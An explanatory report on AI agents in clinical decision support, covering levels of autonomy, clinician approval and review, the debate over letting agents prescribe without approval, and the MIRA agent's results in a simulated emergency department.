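# AI Agents in Clinical Decision Support: Safety Evidence and the Case for Restricting Autonomy

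## What is an AI agent in clinical decision support, and what does autonomy mean?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations for diagnosis, testing or treatment. It usually runs inside the electronic health record, the software that holds a patient's notes, results and orders, and through which most clinical actions pass. Examples include an allergy warning that appears while a doctor types a prescription and a score that estimates a patient's chance of returning to hospital. *Clinical Decision Support*, from the US government's health-technology office (ONC), describes the common design, in which the software combines medical knowledge in computable form with data about one patient and delivers the result in real time.

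An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to pursue a goal over several steps with tools such as record searches and order entry. It can place an order as well as suggest one, so someone has to decide whether a clinician must approve the order first. An agent's autonomy is how much it can do without a clinician taking part.

### From alerts to agents

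The first clinical decision support programs used rules that experts wrote by hand. MYCIN, from the 1970s, advised on antibiotics, and INTERNIST-I, from the early 1980s, suggested diagnoses in internal medicine. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review of 557 studies, describes these programs' reasoning as transparent but brittle, because people had to enter and maintain every piece of knowledge. Simpler rules spread much further. By 2017, more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Rules that check each prescription for allergies, interactions and excessive doses reliably prevent prescribing errors, but clinicians stop heeding warnings when there are too many, a problem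 known as alert fatigue. Risk scores followed, which estimate a patient's chance of readmission or sudden deterioration, and machine learning then let programs learn patterns from examples. Language models came last, and by 2023 they were passing tests in the style of medical licensing exams. Fan and colleagues stress that the older methods are still in use, since an agent may call a hand-written drug-interaction rule or an image classifier as one of its tools.

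### How an agent works through a case

A request for a repeat prescription shows the working cycle. Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks for another 90-day supply through the clinic's website. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm if it gets too high, so clinicians check potassium levels from time to time. This patient's last result was normal, but it is eight months old.

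1. The agent reads the record: the current prescription, diagnoses, allergies and recent notes.
2. It plans. The goal of dealing with the request becomes a list of checks on the dose, blood pressure, kidney function and potassium.
3. It calls a tool. A language model only produces text, so the surrounding software turns part of that text into a search of the laboratory results and runs it.
4. It reads the result, a normal potassium with a date eight months back.
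5. It revises the plan. The old date adds checks that were not on the first list, such as whether another hospital holds a newer result, or whether the patient has since started a second drug that raises potassium.
6. It acts or escalates. Acting could mean renewing the prescription, ordering a blood test, or both. Escalation means handing the case to a clinician because it is uncertain, risky or outside the agent's permitted scope.
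7. It stores a memory of what it found and did, so that the next request does not start from nothing.

The middle steps can repeat many times before the agent does anything that affects the patient. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, divide the same activity into planning, action, reflection and memory. Reflection means that the agent checks its own work, for instance for missing or contradictory data. As an illustration, they describe an agent that follows a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner. It reads each new clotting test, compares it with the trend, looks for an explanation such as missed doses, and raises an urgent or a routine alert. It cannot change the dose without a clinician's consent. Dinc and Ardic do not claim that anyone has validated such a system.

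The third step matters most for safety. Because ordinary software carries out every tool call, the people who configure that software control which calls go through. They can let a model look up results but block it from sending prescriptions, or let it draft a prescription that can't be sent until someone signs it.

### Four levels of autonomy

Four levels separate the main ways of dividing the work.

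| Level | What the agent does | What clinicians do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends | Carry out every action |
| Prior approval | Prepares an action and waits | Authorise it before it takes effect |
| Review afterwards | Acts | Check every case later |
| Sampled review | Acts | Check a fraction of cases later |

Advice only and prior approval keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must take part before an action takes effect. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) contrasts this with keeping a human "on the loop" as a supervisor, which is closer to review afterwards and sampled review.

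If the agent can only give advice, it puts a note beside the lisinopril request: "Potassium last checked eight months ago. Consider a test before renewing." The doctor then opens the order screen and writes the prescription, orders the test, or does neither, so a bad recommendation does harm only if the doctor follows it.

Under prior approval, the agent does the clerical work. It drafts a 30-day renewal and an order for a potassium test, and both stay in the doctor's queue until the doctor clicks to release them. The doctor still makes the decision but starts from a finished draft, and agreeing with a draft takes less effort than working through the case from scratch.

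If the clinic reviews renewals afterwards, the renewal goes to the pharmacy at once and a doctor reads the case that evening or the next morning. A doctor who would have wanted the blood test first can still order it, but the patient may already have the tablets, and stopping them takes a phone call. A day's delay matters little for most patients, but it could matter a good deal for someone whose kidneys had deteriorated since the last test.

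Under sampled review, the agent sends the renewal just as fast, and clinicians later look at, say, one case in twenty. They look at the other nineteen only if the agent escalates them or something goes wrong. Sampling can help estimate how often the agent errs, but it does little to protect the patient with the old potassium result.

Whether to renew with a potassium result that is eight months old depends on the clinic's testing rule, which the agent may not have. A clinic that tests every year would renew, but one that tests every six months would not.

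A single agent can also work at several levels of autonomy within one case. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney medicine, proposes setting thresholds for each task based on the harm an error would cause. It lists monitoring laboratory values and spotting missing tests among the tasks that can run automatically. Under this approach, the agent could flag the old potassium result by itself but still wait for a signature on the prescription.

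Published scales divide the range of autonomy differently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* starts from dental work with no delegation, and its "advisory" level already has the clinician approving or rejecting every output. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their approver corresponds to prior approval. Their observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, so the scale has no level for a doctor who reads every case the next day and corrects some of them. Clinics need to distinguish checking all cases from checking a few, because the two give patients very different protection.

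### Escalation and automation bias

How much protection a given level provides in practice depends partly on whether the agent stops when it should. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a checkpoint, which halts the agent at a fixed step every time, from escalation, which depends on the agent's own assessment of the case. Prior approval is a checkpoint. With review afterwards or sampled review, escalation may be the only way a clinician gets involved before the agent acts. The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* argues that this is a weakness, because AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty than at passing medical exams.

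The other is whether the clinician really checks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss problems the machine did not flag. A doctor with forty renewals in the queue might sign the lisinopril draft without noticing the date of the potassium test. Or the doctor might deal with the potassium because the agent flagged it, but overlook a note about recent fainting that the agent left out. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers as an open design problem. If it is common, prior approval may in practice be close to letting the agent act alone.

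### Autonomy, capability and scope

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic effect of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user reads. At the highest, the agent finds the literature, downloads data, runs the analysis and writes the report while the user watches. Designers can therefore limit a highly capable agent to giving advice, or let a less capable one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task.

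Not everyone separates capability and autonomy so sharply. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also covers a scale by Morris and colleagues on which autonomy rises with general capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes a middle position, in which an assessment of capability informs the level of autonomy an organisation allows but does not determine it. That seems the more useful rule for a hospital. Poor performance is a good reason to refuse an agent permission to act, but even if the agent performs well, the hospital still needs to know who would notice an error and whether anyone could undo it.

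An agent's scope is separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues contrast an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. Medicine has had a narrow autonomous tool for years. Fan and colleagues cite a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that researchers evaluated in primary care. It followed one fixed path to one diagnosis, without the open-ended planning of an agent. Conversely, a system could search a patient's whole record, the guidelines and a drug database, and still only advise.

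Safin and Balta accept that autonomy and scope differ but argue that designers cannot set them independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so the less it should be able to change. They consider two combinations workable under strict rules: an agent that runs unattended but can only read, and a powerful agent that takes each step on a person's command. In their view, an agent that acts alone and also writes to official records is the furthest from practical use. They support this argument with examples from public administration but offer no measurements. One of their distinctions applies well to prescribing: whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A swallowed tablet cannot be taken back even if a doctor approved it, whereas a draft order is easy to delete.

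A clinic can restrict what an agent may act on as well as when it must ask for approval. Under bounded autonomy, the agent can act alone only within a stated list of tasks, patients, drugs or doses, and everything else goes to a clinician. For example, a clinic might let the agent renew unchanged doses of lisinopril for adults with a normal potassium result from the past six months. If a patient's latest result was eight months old, the renewal would go to a doctor regardless of the model's confidence.

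### Advertised autonomy and actual oversight

Very few clinical agents appear to have this kind of freedom. The most direct evidence comes from *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led interview study. Between August and December 2025, the researchers held 45- to 60-minute video interviews with 20 people in the United States who build, install or use AI in healthcare. They chose some participants to cover those three groups, found others through referrals, and stopped when further interviews produced no new themes. They used grounded theory, building categories from what participants said instead of testing a prior hypothesis, and two people independently coded a subset of the transcripts.

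The participants did not agree on what "agentic" means. Developers tended to describe planning, breaking a problem into parts, memory and tool use. Clinicians and the people who install systems in hospitals more often meant a workflow of concrete steps that deliberately excludes open-ended reasoning. Some placed systems on a spectrum. One participant would not call most current products agentic because they do a single task rather than chaining several together. A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword" and joked that people promise next year's agents will do whatever this year's models cannot. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that the confusion matters when a system fails, because the developer can call it a mere tool, the hospital can point to the vendor's claims of autonomy, and the clinician remains liable.

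Participants agreed far more about actual autonomy. Nearly all said that current systems need continuing human oversight, above all for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions, and one described the systems as "0% autonomous". The successful uses were mostly documentation, billing, scheduling and requests for insurers' approval. For decision support, a professor of biomedical engineering described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which are implants that treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. It cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, even though the clinician still had to review and approve the settings before they took effect.

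Participants gave both technical and non-technical reasons for the oversight. They complained of invented facts and inconsistent answers; one reported that a system asked repeatedly about the same patient sometimes found four suitable clinical trials and sometimes none. They also said that surgeons are "on the hook" for the outcome, and that society has no framework for letting a sometimes-wrong system operate in high-stakes settings. Better models alone would not remove those two obstacles. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues add that developers mostly test the wrong things. They cite a review, by an overlapping team, in which 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness and 5% looked at behaviour over time.

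Twenty interviews can show how people in the field talk and what they have seen, but not how many hospitals use each system. The sample leaned towards universities, technology companies and people with technical backgrounds, and included few patients, administrators or regulators. The paper lists only two participants as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. It is a preprint under review, and a grant from the consulting firm Accenture supports its lead author. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings, which is plausible for language-model agents but too broad if it includes fixed-task tools like the retinopathy detector. They also write that autonomy in deployment is decreasing, but a single round of interviews over five months cannot establish a trend.

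The central finding fits what others report. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, a policy paper from June 2026, describes current deployments as substantially human-supervised. Fan and colleagues, who searched the literature up to July 2026, found mostly public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert assessments, with little testing in live care. Utah has deliberately made an exception by approving pilots in which AI renews prescriptions.

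## What are the arguments for and against letting agents act without approval?

Utah's pilots depart from the usual advice that clinicians review and approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in the medical journal The BMJ. Supporters of relaxing this advice cite the shortage of clinicians, the time approval takes, the errors reviewers introduce and the errors doctors already make. Opponents doubt that good test results carry over to patients, and worry about repeated faults, accountability, patients' values and fairness to the poor.

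### Scarce clinicians

One argument for letting agents act without approval is that there are too few doctors, and waiting for care harms patients. An agent that needs approval can help existing clinicians treat more people, but their time still limits how many they can treat. Supporters therefore argue that if an agent can handle some care safely, it should do so without a clinician reviewing each case.

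In an interview with Penn LDI, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, health-policy researcher Alon Bergman argues that supervised AI is a real gain but is "capped by clinician supply", so it cannot close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. He gives the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. A patient who now waits weeks or drives for hours could instead have an online visit with an agent, which would hand over anything serious. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) likewise says that the workforce shortfall creates urgent demand for agents that decide without case-by-case review.

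ALEC, a group that drafts model laws for US states, has proposed a *Clinical AI Services Act* that would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of healthcare provider to address shortages. A similar bill, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would also bar states from using regulation to protect the economic interests of human clinicians. The suspicion behind that provision has some basis. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a national survey of 2,708 physicians, 65.8% said they valued their own autonomy more than an AI model's clinical efficacy. But doctors might give that answer for their patients' sake as well as their own, and the question forced them to choose between autonomy and efficacy.

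Scarcity shows that patients need more care, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent is safe enough to provide it. In Bergman's example, the licensed agent might take histories and recommend next steps but could not prescribe without a clinician, so a rural patient who needs tablets would still need a doctor somewhere. Agents could also increase the demand for doctors. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, physician Rajiva Gupta notes that AI may shorten each task but increase the total amount of care by detecting more abnormalities and prompting more follow-up.

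### The time that approval takes

An agent saves a clinician time only if approving its work takes less effort than doing it. To approve an action responsibly, the clinician has to read the evidence behind it, which is often most of the work. A quick look takes less time but doesn't protect patients, so a clinic might as well drop prior approval for routine tasks.

The premises have good support. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the scholar Price's argument that rushed clinicians have little room for careful oversight and that automation bias will persist even as medical schools teach more about AI. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. The endocrinologist could accept the flag, which could lead to unnecessary treatment, or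 override it, which means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool was right.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time, but they do not conclude that the tool should act alone. If doctors can't check a system properly, a hospital could either remove the check or not use the system, and doctors' lack of time doesn't show which is better.

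The effort needed to check an agent's proposal also varies. The assistant for programming deep brain stimulators saved clinicians time even though their approval was still required. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of agent designs, suggests that reviewers need the relevant evidence, the proposed action and whatever remains uncertain. For the lisinopril renewal, that could be a single line with the potassium result and its date, while a complicated change of treatment might need the whole record. Saving time also doesn't guarantee relief for doctors. A 2025 report from an expert summit held by JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, warns that automation can just as easily increase demands on clinicians, according to Stanford Medicine (2025).

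### The JAMA article and the harmful reviewer

In August 2026 JAMA published the boldest case for autonomy so far, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow; Neal Khosla, who runs the online clinic Curai Health; and Neal's father, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. They argue that language models already rival or outperform doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skill. They predict that autonomous AI will likely be ready for real use in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

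According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, an Italian account of the dispute, Emanuel spent years dismissing Vinod Khosla's claim that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035. He changed his mind after Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, sent him a book predicting that doctors and algorithms would share the care of some patients and machines alone would care for most.

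The article's most distinctive claim is that requiring a doctor's approval makes care worse when an agent is more accurate than the doctor at a task. When the two disagree, the agent will more often be right, but a doctor with the final say will sometimes overrule it. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that Emanuel and his co-authors cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a human to a stronger AI lowered performance. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust automated advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

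Some arithmetic shows when this holds. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 recommendations and 99.9% are right, the figure Emanuel used as an illustration when he spoke to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. That leaves 10 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents 5. If the same reviewer wrongly overrules 1% of the 9,990 correct recommendations, review adds about 100 errors. Now suppose that only 90% are right. The reviewer catches 500 of 1,000 errors and adds 90, so review helps a great deal. In general, if *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils, review reduces errors only when

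*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The claim can therefore be true of one task and false of another, even with the same agent and doctor. Counting errors equally also ignores their severity. If the 5 errors prevented were tenfold overdoses and the 100 added were renewals delayed by a day, patients would be better off with the reviewer. A clinic could also lower *f* by telling reviewers to stop only actions that look dangerous, rather than every action they disagree with.

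A reader commenting on an essay by Prasad, a physician who partly defends the JAMA article, raises a deeper problem with the evidence. In most studies, somebody has already assembled the case and checked the facts, so the doctor has nothing to correct. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only person trying to find out whether the record is true. A drug list that another hospital never updated would mislead the agent, which could not find the error by reasoning over the list, but talking to the patient might reveal it.

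The JAMA essay acknowledges much of this. According to Medical Economics, its caveats are that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, that a few recent studies still found that doctors alone matched or beat AI, and that models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing. Critics also noted the Khoslas' financial interests, since Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and Curai. Prasad replies that doctors who profit from drugs and devices often write JAMA essays recommending them. That is a fair complaint about journals, but it gives no reason to trust this forecast more. Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, as TecnoAndroid notes, so even a company run by one of the essay's authors has not yet adopted what it predicts.

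### Human care as the comparison

A patient who is refused an agent gets either a doctor who can make mistakes or no care at all. If the aim is to reduce harm, an agent has to do better than the care the patient would otherwise receive, but it does not have to be perfect. KFF's podcast *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* attributes the point about perfection to Wachter, and Emanuel also relies on it.

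The principle seems sound, but it is difficult to apply because nobody knows the human error rate well. Emanuel told Southwick that doctors miss diagnoses at a high rate, but "we don't know exactly how high". The right comparison also depends on the patient. An agent could be worse than a good family doctor with AI advice but still better than a three-week wait, which may be the alternative for someone in a county without a clinic.

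A fair comparison between agents and doctors also has to count the cases an agent declines. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care in which the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, even though most involved simple respiratory and urinary complaints. If researchers score only the other 79%, they leave out cases that a doctor would still have to handle.

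### Test results and real patients

Opponents of autonomy argue first that agents have rarely been tested in live care. Real patients leave things out, and their records contain gaps and old mistakes, so high test scores do not show that an agent can safely act alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), in Nature Medicine, reaches this conclusion about comparisons between doctors and AI on clinical reasoning. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who often writes in favour of medical AI, said the JAMA article's case for AI over doctors "remains unproven".

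*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws on the history of quality improvement, the effort to measure and raise standards of care. Its practitioners learned over decades that better processes (such as ordering the right test) often fail to produce better outcomes (such as the patient recovering). Ranji sees AI research repeating the mistake of assuming that they do, and cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure.

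Exam results are not enough to qualify people to practise medicine alone either. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, a paper on the ethics of clinical AI, points out that a student with perfect marks still needs years of supervised residency.

Supporters of autonomy can accept all of these points and still ask for a supervised trial period, like a medical residency. Emanuel says that real-world trials are scarce largely because no one has settled regulation, liability and payment for care without a doctor. If approval rules prevent the trials that would show whether approval is necessary, the lack of evidence cannot justify those rules forever, though it does justify supervising the first trials. Emanuel also responds to critics who cite today's weak evidence that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years. His response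 supports preparing for autonomy but not granting it now.

### Faults that repeat

Every copy of an agent makes the same mistakes, whereas doctors' mistakes vary. Suppose twenty doctors each handle 500 prescription renewals a year, and one of them habitually overlooks old potassium results. That habit exposes 500 patients, but a single agent with the same habit handling all 10,000 renewals would expose 10,000. So an agent could match the average doctor's error rate and still put many more people at risk at once.

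Faults in the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely sold tool for predicting life-threatening infection, went unnoticed before hospitals installed it. Bergman cites it as proof that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good performance on another hospital's patients. He wants each health system to test agents on its own patients before using them.

One advantage of a shared fault is that a single correction fixes it everywhere, whereas retraining twenty doctors takes time and may not work. But someone has to find the fault first. If it affects 10 of the 10,000 renewals and clinicians check a random 5%, there is about a 60% chance that their sample will include none of the ten. Sampled review would find a common fault quickly but could miss a rare, serious one for a year or longer. Prior approval gives a clinician a chance to spot every instance, provided the clinician checks each renewal carefully.

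### Accountability

When a doctor harms a patient, the patient can sue, a licensing board can end the doctor's career and, in extreme cases, a prosecutor can bring charges. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* argues that trust in medicine depends on this system, which needs an identifiable person to answer for each decision. Software cannot lose a licence or feel responsible for a mistake. On this view, an agent should not make decisions that somebody must answer for, however well it performs. ReachMD reports that Sarah Hull, a cardiologist and ethicist at Yale, similarly holds that AI lacks the moral agency that ethical decisions require.

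Ranisch and Salloch think networks of agents increase the danger, because no single human or machine may be clearly responsible for the result. Patients might have to give up the chance to hold anyone responsible in return for better care.

However, organisations can perform many of the functions of accountability. A company or hospital can pay compensation and correct or withdraw a faulty system. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) ties accountability to what each party can know and control, and cites an AMA proposal to share responsibility among developers, hospitals and clinicians. It also describes an agent that records the evidence and the probability of each option at every stage, so that others can review a missed diagnosis.

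Requiring a doctor's approval does not guarantee accountability. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight of automated systems, warns that a supervisor with little real control can become a scapegoat. A doctor who signs forty drafts an hour can easily be named in a lawsuit over an error they may have had no realistic chance of catching. However, an organisation cannot easily replace a person who explains the decision to the patient and takes responsibility for it. Having such a person matters a great deal after a death, and probably less for an unchanged prescription.

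### Patients' values

Many treatment decisions have no single correct answer. One patient accepts severe side effects for a few more months of life, and another doesn't. An agent can therefore choose a medically sound treatment that the patient doesn't want. It might also apply somebody else's priorities. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes an example from Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, in which GPT-4 was asked to take the perspective of a health insurer's representative and produced a scientifically grounded case for denying care, although the patient and the facts had not changed.

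TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports the AMA's conclusion that doctors should remain responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals. But a doctor, like an agent, can misjudge those goals or respond to pressure from an insurer. Because the goals are the patient's, this is strictly an argument for requiring the patient's informed agreement. A doctor's approval helps only if the doctor finds out what the patient wants, and an agent with more time to ask might do that too. The argument is strongest when the options place different burdens on the patient, as surgery and drugs do, and weak when the decision is whether to renew a prescription for a tablet that the patient has already chosen and tolerates well.

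### Second-class care

Agents that act without approval would probably be used first where doctors are scarce or expensive. Wealthier patients would keep a doctor who uses AI, while others would get the AI alone. If a doctor using AI gives better care than AI alone, autonomy would deepen an existing inequality. Wachter has predicted that AI-only care will become medicine's "economy class". Gupta argues that India must avoid AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor, partly because systems validated elsewhere may not suit Indian patients.

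Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to become better than a doctor with AI, in which case the patients who keep their doctors would get worse care. Even if they are wrong, imperfect care from an agent could help the many poor patients who currently get care late or not at all. But such care could also make the shortage of doctors permanent, because a government that can point to an agent in every village has less reason to pay for a doctor there. Whether that happens depends more on budgets than on the agent.

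### Three positions

These arguments lead people to three positions, which differ over what would justify autonomy.

*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* argues that some decisions must stay with people however capable AI becomes, and proposes red lines that apply "regardless of demonstrated AI capability". Hull takes a similar view. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today". That wording leaves some room for change, although he also called medicine "an art" that AI tools augment.

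An agent should gain autonomy one task at a time, after it has performed well under supervision. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether to license AI as states license clinicians, and think independent practice may still be too ambitious. Bergman's version of licensing includes competency exams, a supervised period with real patients and a time-limited licence for a defined scope. According to the Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, Wachter sorts tasks by feasibility and risk, and considers diagnosis one of the hard ones. Gupta's example of limited autonomy is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set its targets and limits, and it can withhold advice or send the patient for help.

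One argument for autonomy is that, for low-risk tasks, the harm of waiting justifies letting agents act before the evidence is complete. The ALEC and Cicero bills come closest to this argument because they treat access as a main reason to create a legal route to autonomy. Cicero's also sorts conditions by risk. Khosla's *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* calls for experiments that put AI in control.

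Supporters of earned authority and supporters of early access could agree on the same first task, such as renewing a prescription unchanged. In the physician survey, 55.2% named the decision to extend a current therapy as a suitable starting point for prescribing AI. The two sides disagree about how much proof must come first. The weakness of early access is that risk depends on the patient as well as the task. For example, a lisinopril renewal can't be called low-risk unless the agent can recognise a patient whose kidneys are failing.

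### Would red lines survive a better agent?

If agents became reliably better than clinicians in real care, for all kinds of patients, several reasons for red lines would disappear. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* holds that clinical judgement comes from experience, such as sitting with dying patients and living with one's own mistakes. If that experience matters because it leads to better decisions, its absence is not a reason to restrict an agent that makes better decisions than clinicians do.

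Refusing to use a superior agent would also harm patients, and Ranisch and Salloch suggest that it might come to count as negligence. They ask whether the norms of the patient-physician relationship are valuable in themselves or because they help people get well. If the norms are a means to health, a different arrangement that produces equal or better results may be acceptable. Someone who defends absolute limits on agents' autonomy would have to say how much worse patients' health may become to preserve human authority.

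Part of the position still holds. The framework paper argues that in certain kinds of care the relationship is part of the treatment, for example when a patient discloses trauma to someone who will bear some responsibility for what happens next. A patient may also want to hear from a person that they are dying, and a more accurate agent would not satisfy that wish. But even this part of the position is narrower than it looks. Ranisch and Salloch note that people sometimes rate AI replies as more empathic than doctors' replies. Prasad guesses that long conversations about the end of life take up perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week, and a nurse or palliative-care doctor could hold many of them. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a cyberattack or power cut takes the computers down. That is a reason to keep doctors in practice, but not to reserve any particular decision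 for them.

An absolute ban on agents acting without approval is easiest to defend for decisions where patients value having a person decide or take responsibility for the result. It is much harder to defend for routine prescription renewals, dose adjustments and test orders, where patients mainly want the right answer.

### The factual questions

Each argument also depends on a claim that evidence could settle.

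| Argument | Factual question |
|---|---|
| Scarce clinicians | Do agents acting alone get patients treated sooner, after counting the cases and follow-up they send to doctors? |
| Time for approval | How long does a careful check take, compared with doing the task unaided? |
| Harmful reviewers | Do reviewers prevent more harm than they cause by overruling correct actions? |
| Human comparison | How often, and how seriously, does the care these patients now receive go wrong? |
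| Test results | Do agents that score well in tests improve outcomes for real patients? |
| Repeated faults | How many patients does a shared fault reach before someone finds it? |
| Accountability | When no clinician approved an action, do harmed patients get an explanation, compensation and a correction? |
| Patients' values | Do agents find out what patients want and act on it, whoever configures them? |
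| Second-class care | Do agents reach people who had no care, or replace doctors they would otherwise have seen? |

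## How well do clinical agents perform in simulated care?

Most tests of clinical agents take place in simulations, where errors can't harm patients. In the most complete simulation of emergency care so far, the agent MIRA reached the right diagnosis more often than two groups of doctors. On HealthAgentBench, a set of tasks built from raw scans and records, the best of six much newer agents fails more than 40% of the tasks. The results differ mainly because the tests give agents different things to work with and score their answers differently.

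### A simulated emergency department

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) tested MIRA in a sealed-off electronic health record containing 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real, anonymised patients from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Every patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis (148 cases), an inflamed gallbladder (129), a blood clot in the lung (90), diverticulitis (a bowel inflammation, 54), pancreatitis (52), a urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23).

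A second language model plays the patient. It has the history doctors recorded for the real patient, and it answers "I don't know" to anything the history doesn't cover. MIRA itself runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and, for planning, uses o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

MIRA starts with only the patient's main symptom and can question the patient and use eleven tools. Five fetch findings from the physical examination, blood, urine and microbiology tests, and imaging. Two search for and schedule procedures. The other four prescribe drugs, write a plan, look up earlier hospital visits (for pancreatic cancer only) and admit the patient, which ends the case. In appendicitis cases, MIRA typically takes a history, plans, requests the examination findings, orders blood tests and then a scan, starts medication, books the operation, adjusts the drugs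 around it and recommends admission.

Ferber and colleagues count more than 85,000 options open to the agent, MIRA. Over 80,000 are procedure codes, which MIRA finds with a text search, so the total makes the task sound harder than it is. For blood tests, MIRA chooses from a list of 246, and the software blocks anything else, so it can't order a test that doesn't exist, though it can still order the wrong one.

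### Diagnosis

MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's discharge diagnosis in 88.9% of the 574 cases. MIRA missed 2 of the 148 cases of appendicitis, but it was right in only 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonias. Appendicitis and gallbladder inflammation make up almost half the cases and pneumonia only 5%, so MIRA's average would differ in a department with a different mix of cases.

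Two groups of doctors in Germany then worked through 311 of the cases, using the same simulated patient and tests through a graphical interface. Four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice got 78.1% right. A group of four residents and two board-certified physicians got 71.1%. MIRA got 87.8%, about 30 more correct diagnoses than the first group. The gap was widest for pancreatitis, at 95.2% against 78.6%, and there was none for pancreatic cancer. The doctors in each group divided the cases without overlap, so the 78.1% comes from four people who each saw about 78 patients, and it doesn't show how often two doctors would have agreed about the same patient.

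MIRA also collected more information. It requested 51.1% of the blood values in the original record, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians, and it asked for examination findings more consistently. It did not order more scans. The interface may explain part of the difference in blood tests, because Ferber and colleagues left out the panels that let a doctor order a full blood count in one step. Ticking forty separate values is tedious for a person but adds almost no work for a language model.

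### Treatment and prescribing

In cases that both MIRA and the board-certified physicians diagnosed correctly, MIRA's prescriptions followed medical guidelines more often, by an average of 35 percentage points. For example, it was more likely to give intravenous fluids for pancreatitis and more consistent about pain relief. Its choice of antibiotics departed from the guidelines in some patients. MIRA also requested 53.5% of the procedures in the record, while the physicians requested 38.3%. Neither could have reached 100%, because the hospital decided on some procedures later in the stay, using information that was not available in the simulation.

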